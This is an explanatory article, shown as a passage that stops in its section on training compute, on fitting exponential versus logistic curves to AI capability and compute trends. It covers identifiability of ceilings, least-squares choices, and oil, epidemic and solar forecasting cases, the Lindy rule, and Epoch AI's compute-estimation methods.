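# Exponential or Logistic: Fitting Curves to AI Capability and Compute Trends in the 2020s

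## Exponential and logistic curves and how they are fitted to data

The measures that researchers use to track artificial intelligence have risen fast since about 2020. Developers train models with far more computation, and the models score higher on standard tests and complete longer tasks without help. People who plot these measures over time mostly agree on the data but disagree about which curve to fit. Some see exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. Others see the early part of an S-curve, which starts in much the same way but then slows and levels off. The two curves give forecasts that soon differ by a large factor. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) point out in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that such forecasts already shape policy and people's choices of study and career.

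### The two equations

A quantity grows exponentially when its growth is proportional to its own size. If y is the quantity and y′ the speed at which it is growing at a given moment, then

y′ = ky

where the constant k is the growth rate. The solution is y(t) = y(0)·e^(kt). The time y takes to double is ln 2 / k, or about 0.693/k, so with k at 0.1 per month y doubles every 6.9 months, however large it has become. Modest differences in doubling time add up quickly. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year and 380-fold in five years. At a doubling time of four months the figures are 8-fold and 32,768-fold.

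Taking the logarithm of an exponential curve gives a straight line, ln y = ln y(0) + kt, with slope k. This is why fast-growing series are drawn on a logarithmic axis, where the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. The best-known AI example is a chart by METR, a research non-profit, of the length of software task that each AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

The logistic curve is the standard symmetric S-curve, and it adds one factor to the exponential:

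y′ = ky(1 − y/L)

Here L is the ceiling, which y approaches but never passes. The factor in brackets, the damping term, is close to 1 while y is tiny compared with L, so the equation is practically y′ = ky. As y nears L, the factor goes to zero and growth stops. The essay *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* explains the damping with an epidemic in which everyone meets randomly chosen friends. At the start, nearly every friend can catch the disease. Once half the population has caught it, only half the friends can, and each case leads to half as many new ones as at the start.

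A logistic curve has three parameters: the growth rate k, the ceiling L, and the inflection point t₀, when absolute growth stops speeding up and starts slowing (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021, *Sigmoids behaving badly*). The table shows a quantity that starts at 1 and at first doubles every period, once without a ceiling and once with a ceiling of 1,000.

| Period | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic as a share of the exponential | Growth of the logistic at that moment, per period |
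|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.99 | 99.7% | 2.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 98.5% | 10.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 60.2 | 94.1% | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 79.7% | 113 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 49.4% | 173 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 19.6% | 109 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 943 | 5.8% | 38 |

Over the first six periods, the quantity grows sixtyfold and the logistic stays within 6% of the exponential, so a measurement error of 10% would hide the difference. The percentage by which the logistic falls below the exponential is almost exactly the percentage of the ceiling it has reached, about 6% at period 6 and about 20% at period 8.

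Absolute growth, in the last column, peaks around period 10, when y is about half of L. Every logistic curve has its inflection point at L/2, because its growth is proportional to y(1 − y/L), a parabola in y that is zero at y = 0 and y = L and highest midway between them. This inflection point appears only on the raw scale. On a logarithmic axis, the slope of the curve is k(1 − y/L), which declines from the start and has fallen to half of k when y reaches L/2. Between periods 6 and 8, absolute growth in the table nearly triples, but the quantity multiplies by 3.4 where the exponential multiplies by 4. Over those periods, the curve accelerates on the raw chart while it visibly begins to bend on the logarithmic one.

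Other S-curves have their inflection points at different fractions of the ceiling. For the Gompertz curve, y = L·exp(−α·e^(−βt)), the inflection point is at about 37% of the ceiling, so a peak in the growth rate implies that a trend is halfway to its ceiling only if the curve is symmetric, like the logistic.

### Shapes other than these two

A series may be neither exponential nor logistic. *Local Quasi-Exponential Growth Models* (2025) applies growth curves based on a more general equation, y′ = λy^α, to tumours in mice. Growth is exponential when α = 1 and slower when α is below 1, but in both cases it has no ceiling. For example, α = 0 gives a straight line on the raw scale and α = ½ gives a quadratic. Doubling times lengthen when α is below 1, as they do on a logistic, so a lengthening doubling time is not enough to show that a ceiling exists.

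With α above 1, growth is superexponential, meaning the doubling time keeps shrinking. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before (α is then about 1.15). The doublings take 12, 10.8, 9.7 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 120 months, so y becomes infinite after ten years. No physical quantity can do that, so the trend must break down before then. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, fitted such curves to six records of computing hardware and rejected a constant doubling time in all six. They also fitted a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Its doubling time also keeps shrinking, but y stays finite at every date.

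A fourth curve in the comparison, the piecewise exponential, appears on a logarithmic axis as two straight lines that meet at a break. Growth speeds up once and then continues at a new constant doubling time. With only a few years of data, this is easy to mistake for superexponential growth, but the two lead to quite different forecasts.

### What the ceiling stands for: users, performance, test scores

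Writers call three quite different things S-curves, and the differences matter because they determine where L comes from.

An adoption curve tracks the number of people or firms that use a technology, so it cannot rise above the number of possible users. In the classical account that Sandberg and colleagues repeat, innovators and early adopters come first, then an early and a late majority, then the laggards, and the curve's ceiling is the sum of these groups. A country's population therefore gives an upper limit on the number of people using a product there, even before a curve is fitted.

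A performance curve records how good or how cheap a technology is, in measures such as bits stored per cubic centimetre, calculations per second or calculations per dollar. The number of potential users does not limit these measures. Physics or cost may well impose a ceiling, but its level is usually unknown while the technology is improving. The evidence that performance also follows an S-curve, a long-held view in management writing, is weaker than the view's popularity suggests. *technological evolution and radical* (2005), an abstract of research on 14 technologies in four markets, reports that performance did not follow a single S-curve but moved in steps, with sharp improvements after long periods without any.

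No system can score above 100% on a test, so scores can flatten while the underlying ability keeps rising. Suppose that ability rises by the same amount every year without limit, and that the chance of a right answer is a logistic function of ability minus difficulty. Average scores on a test of uniform difficulty could then run 12%, 50%, 88% and 98% in successive years, tracing an S-curve even though ability rises steadily. According to Ge and colleagues, METR argued for this reason that accuracy scores cannot show whether growth is exponential, and introduced a measure that has no upper limit.

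For adoption and test scores, a forecaster can often set the ceiling L before looking at the trend, leaving two parameters to estimate instead of three. For performance, the forecaster has to estimate L along with the other two, and data from the early part of a curve contain almost no information about it.

### Raw values and logarithms

The usual way to fit a curve is least squares. A computer searches for the parameters, such as the growth rate and ceiling, that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the data and the curve. The analyst must first decide whether to use the differences between the values or between their logarithms. On a series that spans several orders of magnitude, this choice can affect the result as much as the choice of curve.

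When a curve is fitted to raw values by least squares, the same percentage error counts more at larger values. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4, the length of task it completes half the time, at 4 minutes. If a later model's horizon is 160 minutes, a curve that runs 10% too high at both points misses the first by 0.4 minutes and the second by 16. The squared errors are 0.16 and 256, so the later one counts 1,600 times as much. On logarithms, both errors are ln 1.1, or about 0.095, and they count equally.

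Early points therefore hardly affect a raw fit. A curve that passes through 20 minutes where the measurement is 4 misses by 16 minutes, which adds the same amount to the sum of squared errors as a 10% miss at 160 minutes. On logarithms, the fivefold miss counts about 285 times as much as the 10% one. A raw fit is thus close to a fit of the last few large values, and the curve can be wrong by a large factor everywhere else. A logarithmic fit has the opposite weakness. An error between 2 and 4 seconds at the start of a series counts as much as one between 2 and 4 hours at the end, so a few small, badly measured early values can tilt the whole line.

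Whether to fit raw values or their logarithms depends on the errors in the data and the purpose of the forecast. Least squares suits data whose scatter is roughly bell-shaped and about the same size everywhere. Raw values meet that condition if the errors are additive (every reading is off by some number of minutes, whatever its size), and logarithms do if the errors are multiplicative (every reading is off by some percentage). *Local Quasi-Exponential Growth Models* writes out both versions. Researchers can check which applies to their data. *On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling* (2014), on how animals' energy use varies with body mass, found scatter proportional to the size of the values and so fitted logarithms. The purpose of the forecast may favour the other choice. *Predicting the popularity of online content* (2008) found that its data suited least squares on a logarithmic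 scale, but the forecasting error of practical interest was on the ordinary scale, and minimising error on one scale does not minimise it on the other.

For quantities that grow a hundredfold or more, proportional errors are the more natural assumption, so fitting to logarithms is the better default. A straight-line fit to the logarithms also assumes that the points follow a line and that their errors are independent. Nagy and colleagues found that neither assumption held for their six hardware series, and that neighbouring points tended to miss the line in the same direction. Correlated points carry less information than the same number of independent ones.

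In the disagreement over METR's data, METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the minutes, while Ge and colleagues fit a logistic curve to the minutes themselves. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable, since each minimises a different error.

### In-sample fit and held-out data

In-sample fit is how closely a curve matches the data it was fitted to. Papers report it more often than any other measure, but it favors complex curves. *Using information criteria to select forecasting model (Part 1)* (2016), from the software company SAS, fits increasingly flexible curves to a short series of weekly sales. The error on those sales is 18% for a constant average, 15% for a straight line, 8% for a quadratic and 0% for a cubic. The cubic has four adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through any four weeks of sales, even if they are pure noise.

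As the ceiling L becomes very large, the term y/L vanishes and the logistic becomes an exponential, so every exponential is a limiting case of the logistic. With the same data and the same measure of error, the best logistic must therefore fit at least as well as the best exponential, even when the process that generated the data is exponential. Random scatter will usually make it fit slightly better, because a few low readings at the end are enough for the fitting procedure to find a finite ceiling that accommodates them. A lower in-sample error for the logistic is therefore expected whether the underlying growth is exponential or logistic.

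One way statisticians guard against overfitting is to penalize a model for each parameter. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) can be written as 2p + N·ln(RSS/N), where p is the number of parameters, N the number of data points and RSS the sum of squared errors; lower is better. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces 2p with p·ln N. With 15 data points, the number of frontier models in the data of Ge and colleagues, an extra parameter has to reduce the RSS by only about 12% to lower the AIC and about 17% to lower the BIC.

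Nagy and colleagues applied both criteria to their four curves. The differences among the superexponential forms were much too small to rank them, although the curves were close together over the period with data and diverged widely when extended a few decades. The researchers concluded that in-sample fits are unreliable even with the penalties.

The other remedy is to fit the curve to one part of the data and score it on the rest. An extra parameter improves that score only if it describes something real, because accidental patterns in the first part do not recur in the second. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2012) gives a checklist of 32 rules, one of which is not to use within-sample fit to select the most accurate time-series model.

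The best way to hold out data depends on the question. Nguyen and Fithian use five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts, fits to four, scores the fifth, and repeats until each part has been scored. This suits their purpose, which is to estimate each model's time horizon from its successes and failures, without using release dates. It suits forecasting much less well, because a point removed from the middle of a trend has neighbours on both sides, and almost any smooth curve will pass near it. A forecaster is missing a block at one end, the future, and Sandberg and colleagues stress that this missing part is not a random sample.

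The textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* describes a test that follows time order, in which the forecaster fits the model to the observations up to some date, predicts the next one, moves the date forward, and averages the errors. In its example, a drift forecast of the daily Dow Jones index, the typical error is 22.7 points against 22.5 in-sample. The two are close because the method estimates a single number from hundreds of observations. The gap is likely to be much larger for a three-parameter logistic curve fitted to fifteen observations. The test also removes the most recent points, which is a larger problem on a series that short, and if the trend is still rising, those points are the most likely to show any slowdown.

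## Why early data cannot show where growth will level off

While a quantity on a logistic curve is far below its ceiling L, its percentage growth rate hardly changes. The rate is 0.99 times its initial value k when the quantity is at 1% of L, and 0.95 times k at 5%. The ceiling's only effect over this fivefold rise is a 4% drop in the growth rate. Measurements from this stretch give a good estimate of k but very little information about L, and therefore little about the inflection point.

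Sandberg and colleagues concluded in a 2021 paper that S-curve forecasts tend to be poor unless the data cover growth both before and after the inflection point. For some S-curves, even perfect early data show no sign of the ceiling, and for the rest, ordinary measurement error is usually enough to hide it.

### Ceilings that leave no early trace

Three exact readings of a logistic curve determine all its parameters. This works because the damping term is a straight-line function of y, so the smallest early slowdown fixes the rest of the line. Real processes need not slow down in that way. Sandberg and colleagues therefore replace 1 − y/L with a general damping function H(y), which is 1 when y is near zero and falls to zero at the ceiling:

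y′ = k·H(y)·y

They then examine the family

H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

where "min" picks the smaller of the two numbers. As long as y is below L/2, the second number is greater than 1, so H equals 1 and the equation is exactly y′ = ky. There is no damping at all. Above L/2, H falls in a straight line and reaches zero at L. The growth H(y)·y is highest at L/2, so the inflection point comes at the very moment damping begins. From there on the equation reads y′ = 2ky(1 − y/L), which is the upper half of a logistic curve with the same ceiling and twice the growth rate.

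Sandberg and colleagues plot this curve for ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. All four follow the same exponential up to 0.25, where the one with the lowest ceiling starts to diverge. A researcher with unlimited, error-free measurements of y up to 0.2 cannot tell whether it will stop at 0.5 or at 5. Sharp, Browning and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry*, call a parameter structurally identifiable if an infinite amount of perfect data would determine its value. The ceiling in this family is not structurally identifiable from data that stop below L/2.

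Early data cannot show where growth will level off when a process runs at full speed until it meets a hard limit, and the same may be true when a technology spreads through several groups of users. As *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* points out, if the later groups behave differently from the first, early sales contain no information about when the majority will stop buying. In a similar example, Sandberg and colleagues simulated two outbreaks, each in a population split into groups of 10% and 90%. The groups' immunity and incubation periods differ between the two outbreaks, yet the case curves coincide for 18 days and then diverge sharply.

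Passing the inflection point does not determine the ceiling either, unless the forecaster knows the shape of the curve. Sandberg and colleagues draw four curves that are identical up to an inflection point at 0.5, after which H falls with a slope of −1, −1.5, −2 or −3. Their ceilings are 1, 0.83, 0.75 and 0.67, respectively. Fitting a logistic to the shared part gives a ceiling of 1 in every case, but that number comes from the choice of formula. Sandberg and colleagues call this "spurious certainty".

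### Faint traces in noisy data

Suppose the process is logistic and the forecaster knows it. The quantity in the earlier table with a ceiling of 1,000 has values of 3.99, 15.8 and 60.2 at periods 2, 4 and 6. The forecaster can use those three values to solve for the ceiling and get exactly 1,000. The next table shows what the same calculation gives when the last reading is slightly wrong and the other two are perfect.

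| Error in the last reading | Ceiling the three readings imply | Ceiling as a multiple of the last reading |
|---|---|---|
| 20% too low | 122 | 2.5 |
| 10% too low | 236 | 4.4 |
| 3% too low | 524 | 9.0 |
| None | 1,000 | 16.6 |
| 3% too high | 7,300 | 118 |
| 5% too high | No ceiling | – |

An error of 3% can put the estimated ceiling as low as 524 or as high as 7,300, depending on its direction, and an error of more than about 3.5% on the high side leaves the fit with no ceiling at all. The same readings give the growth rate quite accurately throughout. This is weak, or practical, non-identifiability, meaning that the ceiling could be estimated in principle, but not from data of this quality. Sandberg and colleagues cite an analysis by Daly and colleagues showing that early data are sensitive to the growth rate, k, and almost insensitive to the ceiling, L, and that this reverses after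 the inflection point.

Enough readings with independent errors will eventually separate a logistic from an exponential. Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, fitted growth and epidemic models to simulated data, 500 times for each set-up. Uncertainty about a parameter generally shrank as the data covered a longer period, and tended to grow with the noise and with the number of parameters estimated together.

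A close fit does not show that the forecaster has picked the right formula. Browning and Simpson (2022), in *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*, simulated the growth of small tumours over 21 days with a four-parameter model and added measurement noise. They fitted a range of models to the data, from a two-parameter logistic to a spatial model with eight parameters, and the fitted curves were indistinguishable by eye. At a realistic level of noise, the Akaike criterion could separate only the eight-parameter model from the others. Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam had reached much the same conclusion about technology forecasts in 1998, also using simulated series.

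Sandberg and colleagues ran a simulation to show how knowledge from outside the data can help. The true curve was a logistic with a growth rate (k) of 1, a ceiling (L) of 1 and an inflection point at time 0. They sampled it at five times before the inflection point, from −5 to −1, and added bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. They estimated the parameters by Bayesian updating, which starts with a prior probability for each possible value and reweights it by how well that value fits the data. Over 500 repetitions, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 (standard deviation 0.14) when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 (standard deviation 0.19) when the correct rate was supplied.

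Those averages make the method look more accurate than it is. The true values at the five times are 0.007, 0.018, 0.047, 0.119 and 0.269, so the noise is at least as large as the first three. The prior on the ceiling was uniform from 0 to 2, so its average was 1, the true value. Ignoring the data and answering 1 every time would have been more accurate than both estimates. If the true ceiling had been 10, none of the 500 runs could have found it, because the prior ruled out anything above 2. The simulation is weak evidence even that knowing k improves the estimate of L, since relying more on the prior would also have moved the estimate towards 1. Sandberg and colleagues warn that a single run is far more uncertain than the average of 500.

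### Where the wrong estimates tend to land

Early estimates of where growth will level off do not scatter evenly around the truth, so averaging them does not remove the error. Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to the cumulative cases from a simulated outbreak at successive dates and recorded each fit's inflection point and final count. Until the real inflection point, at about time 20, the fitted one stayed close to the date of the forecast. They also describe a tendency for early estimates of the ceiling to settle near twice the current level. These two errors are equivalent, because a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point.

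The table of implied ceilings suggests why published logistic forecasts are likely to lean towards near ceilings. A distant ceiling changes the early curve so little that it hardly improves the fit, so only a near one can account for a few low readings at the end. The larger the shortfall in those readings, the closer the fitted ceiling comes to twice the last reading. High readings at the end push the fitted ceiling towards infinity, and an analyst who gets that result will probably report an exponential instead of a logistic curve.

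Twice the current level, y, is a defensible guess for someone who knows nothing about the ceiling, L. If L could be any size, a standard assumption is that the chance of it exceeding some value x is y/x, which gives even odds that L is above 2y. Sandberg and colleagues report that in practice L regularly turns out to be much greater. They add that an observer is unlikely to be in the middle of an S-curve, since most points on it lie close to zero or the ceiling. When a logistic curve climbs from 1% to 99% of its ceiling, it spends only about 24% of that time between 25% and 75%.

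### Oil

Oil is the longest-running test of whether people can predict where growth will level off. Cumulative extraction from a finite deposit should follow an S-curve, with yearly production rising until the curve's inflection point and then falling. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert forecast that US production would peak around 1970 and global production between 1985 and 2000.

Sandberg and colleagues collected predictions of when world oil production would peak and found a steady stream of announcements that the peak was near, while production kept rising. World oil demand was still growing in 2025, by 0.7%, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*. The forecasters had plenty of data and good reason to expect a ceiling, since oil is finite and eventually becomes too expensive to extract. But not all of them fitted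 an S-curve, so not all of these misses are evidence against logistic fits.

Hubbert's US forecast did much better. American crude output peaked in 1970 and stayed below that level until shale drilling took it to new highs in the late 2010s. Hubbert took the ceiling from geologists' estimates of how much oil the country could ever yield, and used the production curve only for the timing. The later recovery came from oil that those estimates had left out.

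### Epidemics

An epidemic is close to the ideal case for an S-curve because the mechanism that slows it is well understood. Curves fitted after an outbreak is over tend to be excellent, as they were for the early COVID-19 outbreaks in China. Forecasts made during an outbreak did much worse. Sandberg and colleagues cite a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that predicted a worldwide peak in late October and 14.12 million total infections. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high. Government decisions and later waves that nobody had modelled explain some of the error, but the forecasts were consistently too low.

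Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability* (PNAS), used Spain's first COVID-19 wave to examine why early data cannot show where growth will level off. Their model adds a group of people in lockdown to a standard epidemic model. People enter lockdown at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. Lockdown slows the spread whatever the values of p and q, so the curve of active cases always bends. The long-run growth rate is βp/(p + q) − r, where β is the transmission rate and r here stands for the rate at which patients recover or die. The epidemic peaks and declines if this growth rate is negative, but settles into a new, slower exponential if it is positive.

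Their median estimates for Spain, all per day, are β = 0.425, r = 0.021, p = 0.007 and q = 0.062. With these values, the number of active cases doubles every 1.7 days before the lockdown and, after a long bend, every 31 days. On a chart the bend would look like the approach to a ceiling, but growth in the model doesn't level off until the disease begins to run out of people to infect. A logistic or Gompertz curve has a built-in ceiling, so anyone who fits one will interpret every bend as a sign of that ceiling.

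From the data up to 29 March, Castro and colleagues calculated a 26% chance that the measures in force would produce a peak. The peak came around 18 April, but the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, so the peak does not prove the forecast wrong. It does show that the bend in the curve had given little information about the outcome. The fits looked more precise after the peak, yet case numbers departed from the most likely forecast within about two weeks, and the estimated end date of the epidemic still had a spread of about three months.

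Castro and colleagues also repeated the exercise on simulated data without noise, using only the growing phase. The paths compatible with the data still varied widely. However, the estimated chance of the epidemic coming under control was only 3%, so its direction was clear even though its size was not. Adding data points did not always narrow the range.

An S-curve worked for the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto. In *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, Hsieh and Cheng (2006) fitted the Richards curve, a logistic with an extra parameter that allows asymmetry, to the cumulative cases up to successive dates. The first wave reached its inflection point on 25 March and ended with 144 cases.

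| Data up to | Estimated size of the first wave | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March, the turning point | 60 | 55–65 |
| 4 April | 141 | 116–165 |
| 14 April | 143 | 137–148 |
| 26 April | 144 | 142–146 |

At the turning point, the estimate was less than half the true figure, and its whole confidence interval was far too low. Ten days later, 22 days before the wave ended, the estimate was almost exactly right. That was early enough to be useful, but growth had already slowed. An undetected patient then set off a second wave, which no fit to the first could have predicted, and the total rose to 249. Hsieh and Cheng could detect the outbreak's three turning points 10, 5 and 7 days after they occurred. They did so in retrospect, using cases dated by symptom onset, so health officials working with reports as they came in would probably have needed longer.

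*Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* (Zhao, Musa and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern for Zika in eight Brazilian states in 2015 and 2016. Its forecasts of the final number of cases became reasonably accurate shortly after the turning point. Even with the complete record, the estimated date of the turning point depended on which S-curve was fitted. For Bahia, the Gompertz curve gave 20 February 2016 and the Richards curve gave 13 March.

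### Solar power

The IEA publishes annual scenarios of how much solar capacity the world will install, and for many years these had annual installations levelling off almost immediately. In early 2016 it projected about 50 gigawatts (GW) of new capacity a year, ScienceAlert reported. The main scenario in its 2018 outlook had the world adding only 90 GW a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). In 2025 the world added more than 600 GW (PV Tech, *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*), nearly seven times the rate projected for a decade later.

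The IEA's *Solar PV grew faster than any other fuel in 2016* (2017) put the agency's five-year forecast for renewables 12% above the previous year's, mostly because of solar in China and India. In May 2021, the agency raised its forecast for wind and solar growth by 25% after only six months, as Evans (2021) reported in *‘Exceptional new normal’*. Writing in pv magazine, Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University reviewed every World Energy Outlook from 1993 to 2022. The projections of total energy demand, which changes slowly, were largely accurate, but those for solar, which grew quickly, were far too low.

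The IEA's solar scenarios are best taken as evidence that people, too, tend to place the inflection point at the present, whether or not they use an equation. The scenarios are not logistic fits, so they do not illustrate the statistical bias directly. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Koomey explains that the main scenario assumes roughly constant government policy, and that the IEA updated its starting point each year without changing the flat path that followed. He finds this hard to square with the cost of solar panels, which has fallen by 20–25% with each doubling of cumulative production. Two decades of installations at 100 GW a year would make panels much cheaper, so demand ought to grow. He adds that if policy had driven the past growth, the same policy should have continued to drive it.

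Extending an exponential can also greatly overestimate solar growth, even while sceptics are underestimating it. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) calculated that if the 42.5% annual growth of 1983–2013 continued, solar would supply 20% of the world's energy in 2027. The paper included this calculation only to show what a continued trend would imply, and solar will not reach that share by then. In the IEA scenario that Lopez and his co-authors discuss, supplying 18% of primary energy in 2050 takes 15.5 terawatts of solar capacity, about 25 years of installations at the 2025 rate.

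The IEA may yet be right about a plateau, though a forecaster who expects one every year will eventually be right. Its 2025 outlook projects that solar additions will average 540 GW a year to 2035, as pv magazine reported, in large part because of difficulties connecting solar to power grids. China accounted for more than half of the 2025 total, and PV Tech attributes China's growth that year to developers hurrying to finish projects before the rules changed.

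These cases cannot show how often S-curve forecasts fail, because the people who collected them were looking for failures. Sandberg and colleagues also say that they have no comprehensive set of COVID-19 forecasts. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander adds UN projections that falling birth rates were about to stabilize. He gives first place in his list of failures to the logistic fit that Ge and colleagues made to METR's data in early 2026. The cases all err in the same direction, which is also the direction the simulations lead one to expect.

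### What improves a forecast

All the remedies bring in information that the early trend does not contain. The most powerful is a ceiling known on independent grounds, such as a test's maximum score. With L fixed, the logistic can be rewritten as

ln(y/(L − y)) = k(t − t₀)

which is a straight line in t that crosses zero at the inflection point.

When the ceiling L is known, the shape of the damping still matters, but much less. For a quantity that starts far below its ceiling, a logistic reaches its inflection point when the undamped exponential would have reached L. In the family with H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L), the inflection point comes when the exponential reaches L/2, which is one doubling time earlier. Other shapes could delay the inflection point further. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* recommends drawing the exponential up to the known ceiling, then estimating how far the real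 curve will lag behind it.

Sandberg and colleagues mention a rule of thumb from a paper on COVID-19 that predictions become reliable once the current value, y, exceeds a third of the ceiling, L. They point out that the paper badly underestimated L, so y seemed to have passed that mark when it had not. The rule can help only a forecaster who has an estimate of L from a source other than the fitted curve.

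Even a well-founded ceiling from outside the data may not be the one that stops the growth. In a population that mixes at random, an epidemic should stop spreading once a share 1 − 1/R₀ has caught it, where R₀ is the number of people each case infects at the start. Hsieh and Cheng estimated R₀ at 3.41 for Toronto's first wave, which would give a ceiling of 71% of the population, but quarantine and infection control stopped the outbreak at 249 cases. The ceiling may also come from a doubtful source. *Beyond 2050* (2025) models solar capacity with a logistic curve based on future values from published scenarios. It uses an IEA scenario as its reference, although it notes that the IEA has repeatedly underestimated solar.

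A forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling can sometimes use knowledge of the mechanism instead, such as how people mix in an epidemic or the physics that limits an aircraft engine's speed. Sharp and colleagues note that when parameters are not identifiable in practice, better measurements, more measurements, or outside knowledge of some parameters can solve the problem. If even perfect data could not determine the ceiling, the forecaster may have to change the model.

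If neither is available, Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound. Theodore Modis, whom they cite, recommends making several fits with different weights on the data points and keeping the highest ceiling, which usually comes from weighting recent points heavily. This would have worked in Toronto, where 60 cases was indeed a minimum. An estimated inflection point can likewise be treated as the earliest date, though this shows little more than that the inflection may still lie ahead.

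Reading the fitted ceiling as a lower bound is a heuristic, and it has exceptions. If a process grows at full speed and then stops abruptly, its early data show no bend and look the same as data from growth that will continue for a long time. A logistic fitted to the early data will give a ceiling far above the true one, or no ceiling at all.

### The "Lindy" default

Alexander proposes that forecasters who know neither a ceiling nor a mechanism fall back on Lindy's Law, by which a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old in 2026. By default, then, forecasters would expect it to last another seven years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two.

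The arithmetic comes from an argument that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published in 1993. Suppose someone comes across a process at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If its age is a, the chance that its total life exceeds some length T is a/T, and the chance that it ends within the next x years is

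x/(a + x)

With a = 7, this is 2/9, or 22%, for x = 2 and one half for x = 7. Alexander gives the example of two geysers. One that last erupted 100,000 years ago is very unlikely to erupt in the next hour, while one that erupted ten minutes ago is quite likely to. The formula gives the second geyser a 60/70, or 86%, chance.

The 22% chance that the trend ends within two years depends on choices that the rule does not settle. The formula behind it gives a median remaining life of seven years, but an infinite mean. If "on average" literally means a mean of seven years, the corresponding distribution (Pareto with exponent 2) gives a 40% chance that the trend ends within two years. Alexander says he does not know what assuming a Pareto distribution means in the case of AI. The starting date is also unsettled, because he states the rule in terms of the time since the trend last changed and notes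 that AI has been improving dramatically since at least 2017.

| Age of the trend in 2026 | Assumption about remaining life | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years (since 2019) | Median equals age | 22% |
| 9 years (since 2017) | Median equals age | 18% |
| 2 years (if the pace last changed in 2024) | Median equals age | 50% |
| 7 years (since 2019) | Mean equals age | 40% |

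The Lindy rule estimates that a trend will last as long again as it already has. The same reasoning, applied to a quantity's size instead of its age, puts the ceiling at twice the current level. These two guesses conflict. A quantity that has doubled every seven months for seven years has doubled 12 times, a rise of about 4,100-fold. The Lindy rule gives even odds of at least another 4,100-fold rise, while the guess based on size gives even odds that less than one doubling is left. Nothing in the data favours either guess, so a forecaster who uses the Lindy rule has made a substantive choice to assume ignorance of the end date rather than of the ceiling.

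Gott's argument also assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment. But people notice a trend when it has become steep enough to matter, which may happen at a particular stage of its growth. The rule also assumes that nothing is known about how long such processes usually last, when something almost always is. Sandberg and colleagues allow that the principle can apply to the timing of an inflection point if the starting date is known, but they urge caution and refer readers to two critiques by the physicist Carlton Caves.

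When Hubbert made his forecast in 1956, Americans had been drilling for oil for 97 years, since the first commercial well of 1859. The rule would have given a 13% chance that growth would end by 1970, with a median date of 2053. Hubbert came within a year or so of the peak using an estimate of how much oil there was, which the rule does not take into account.

Alexander would not disagree, since he offers the rule only for cases of real ignorance and says that understanding the process is the best way to predict a trend. He uses the rule mainly to argue that anyone who says AI will level off before some worrying point should either present a model of the process or explain why the default does not apply. That demand is reasonable, but it applies equally to anyone who says the trend will continue for a particular number of years. AI is also not a complete mystery. As Alexander says, forecasters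 know how data centres work and what they cost to build, so they can ask directly how long that part of the trend can continue.

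## Training compute since 2020

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication, and write large numbers in the form 2e25, meaning 2 followed by 25 zeros. Of the measures of AI progress that have risen since 2020, training compute is the most closely tied to resources whose supply can be estimated. Every operation takes chips, electricity and money, so a forecaster can compare a fitted curve with the likely supply of each.

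Most public figures come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute with a database of more than 3,700 models.

### How Epoch arrives at a figure

Some developers publish their training compute. For the rest, Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three methods. One is to count the operations, which Epoch does when the sizes of the model and its training data are known. For a typical language model, this comes to about 6 × the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) × the number of words or word fragments it trains on.

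If the hardware is known, Epoch multiplies chip time by chip speed to estimate training compute. OpenAI disclosed that its image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 days of V100 chip time to train. A V100 can perform 125 trillion operations a second, and Epoch assumed training ran at 30% of this speed, which gives 2,500 × 125e12 × 0.3 × 86,400 seconds, or 8.1e21 FLOP.

When a developer doesn't disclose enough to calculate a model's training compute directly, Epoch estimates it from the model's test scores. It fits S-curves to the scores of models whose compute is known, then uses the curves to find the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. This assumes that the developer turns compute into test scores about as efficiently as the others do. If the developer has found a better training method, its model will score higher for the same compute, and the estimate will be too high. Epoch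 advises against using these estimates to study how scores depend on compute, since they are themselves based on scores.

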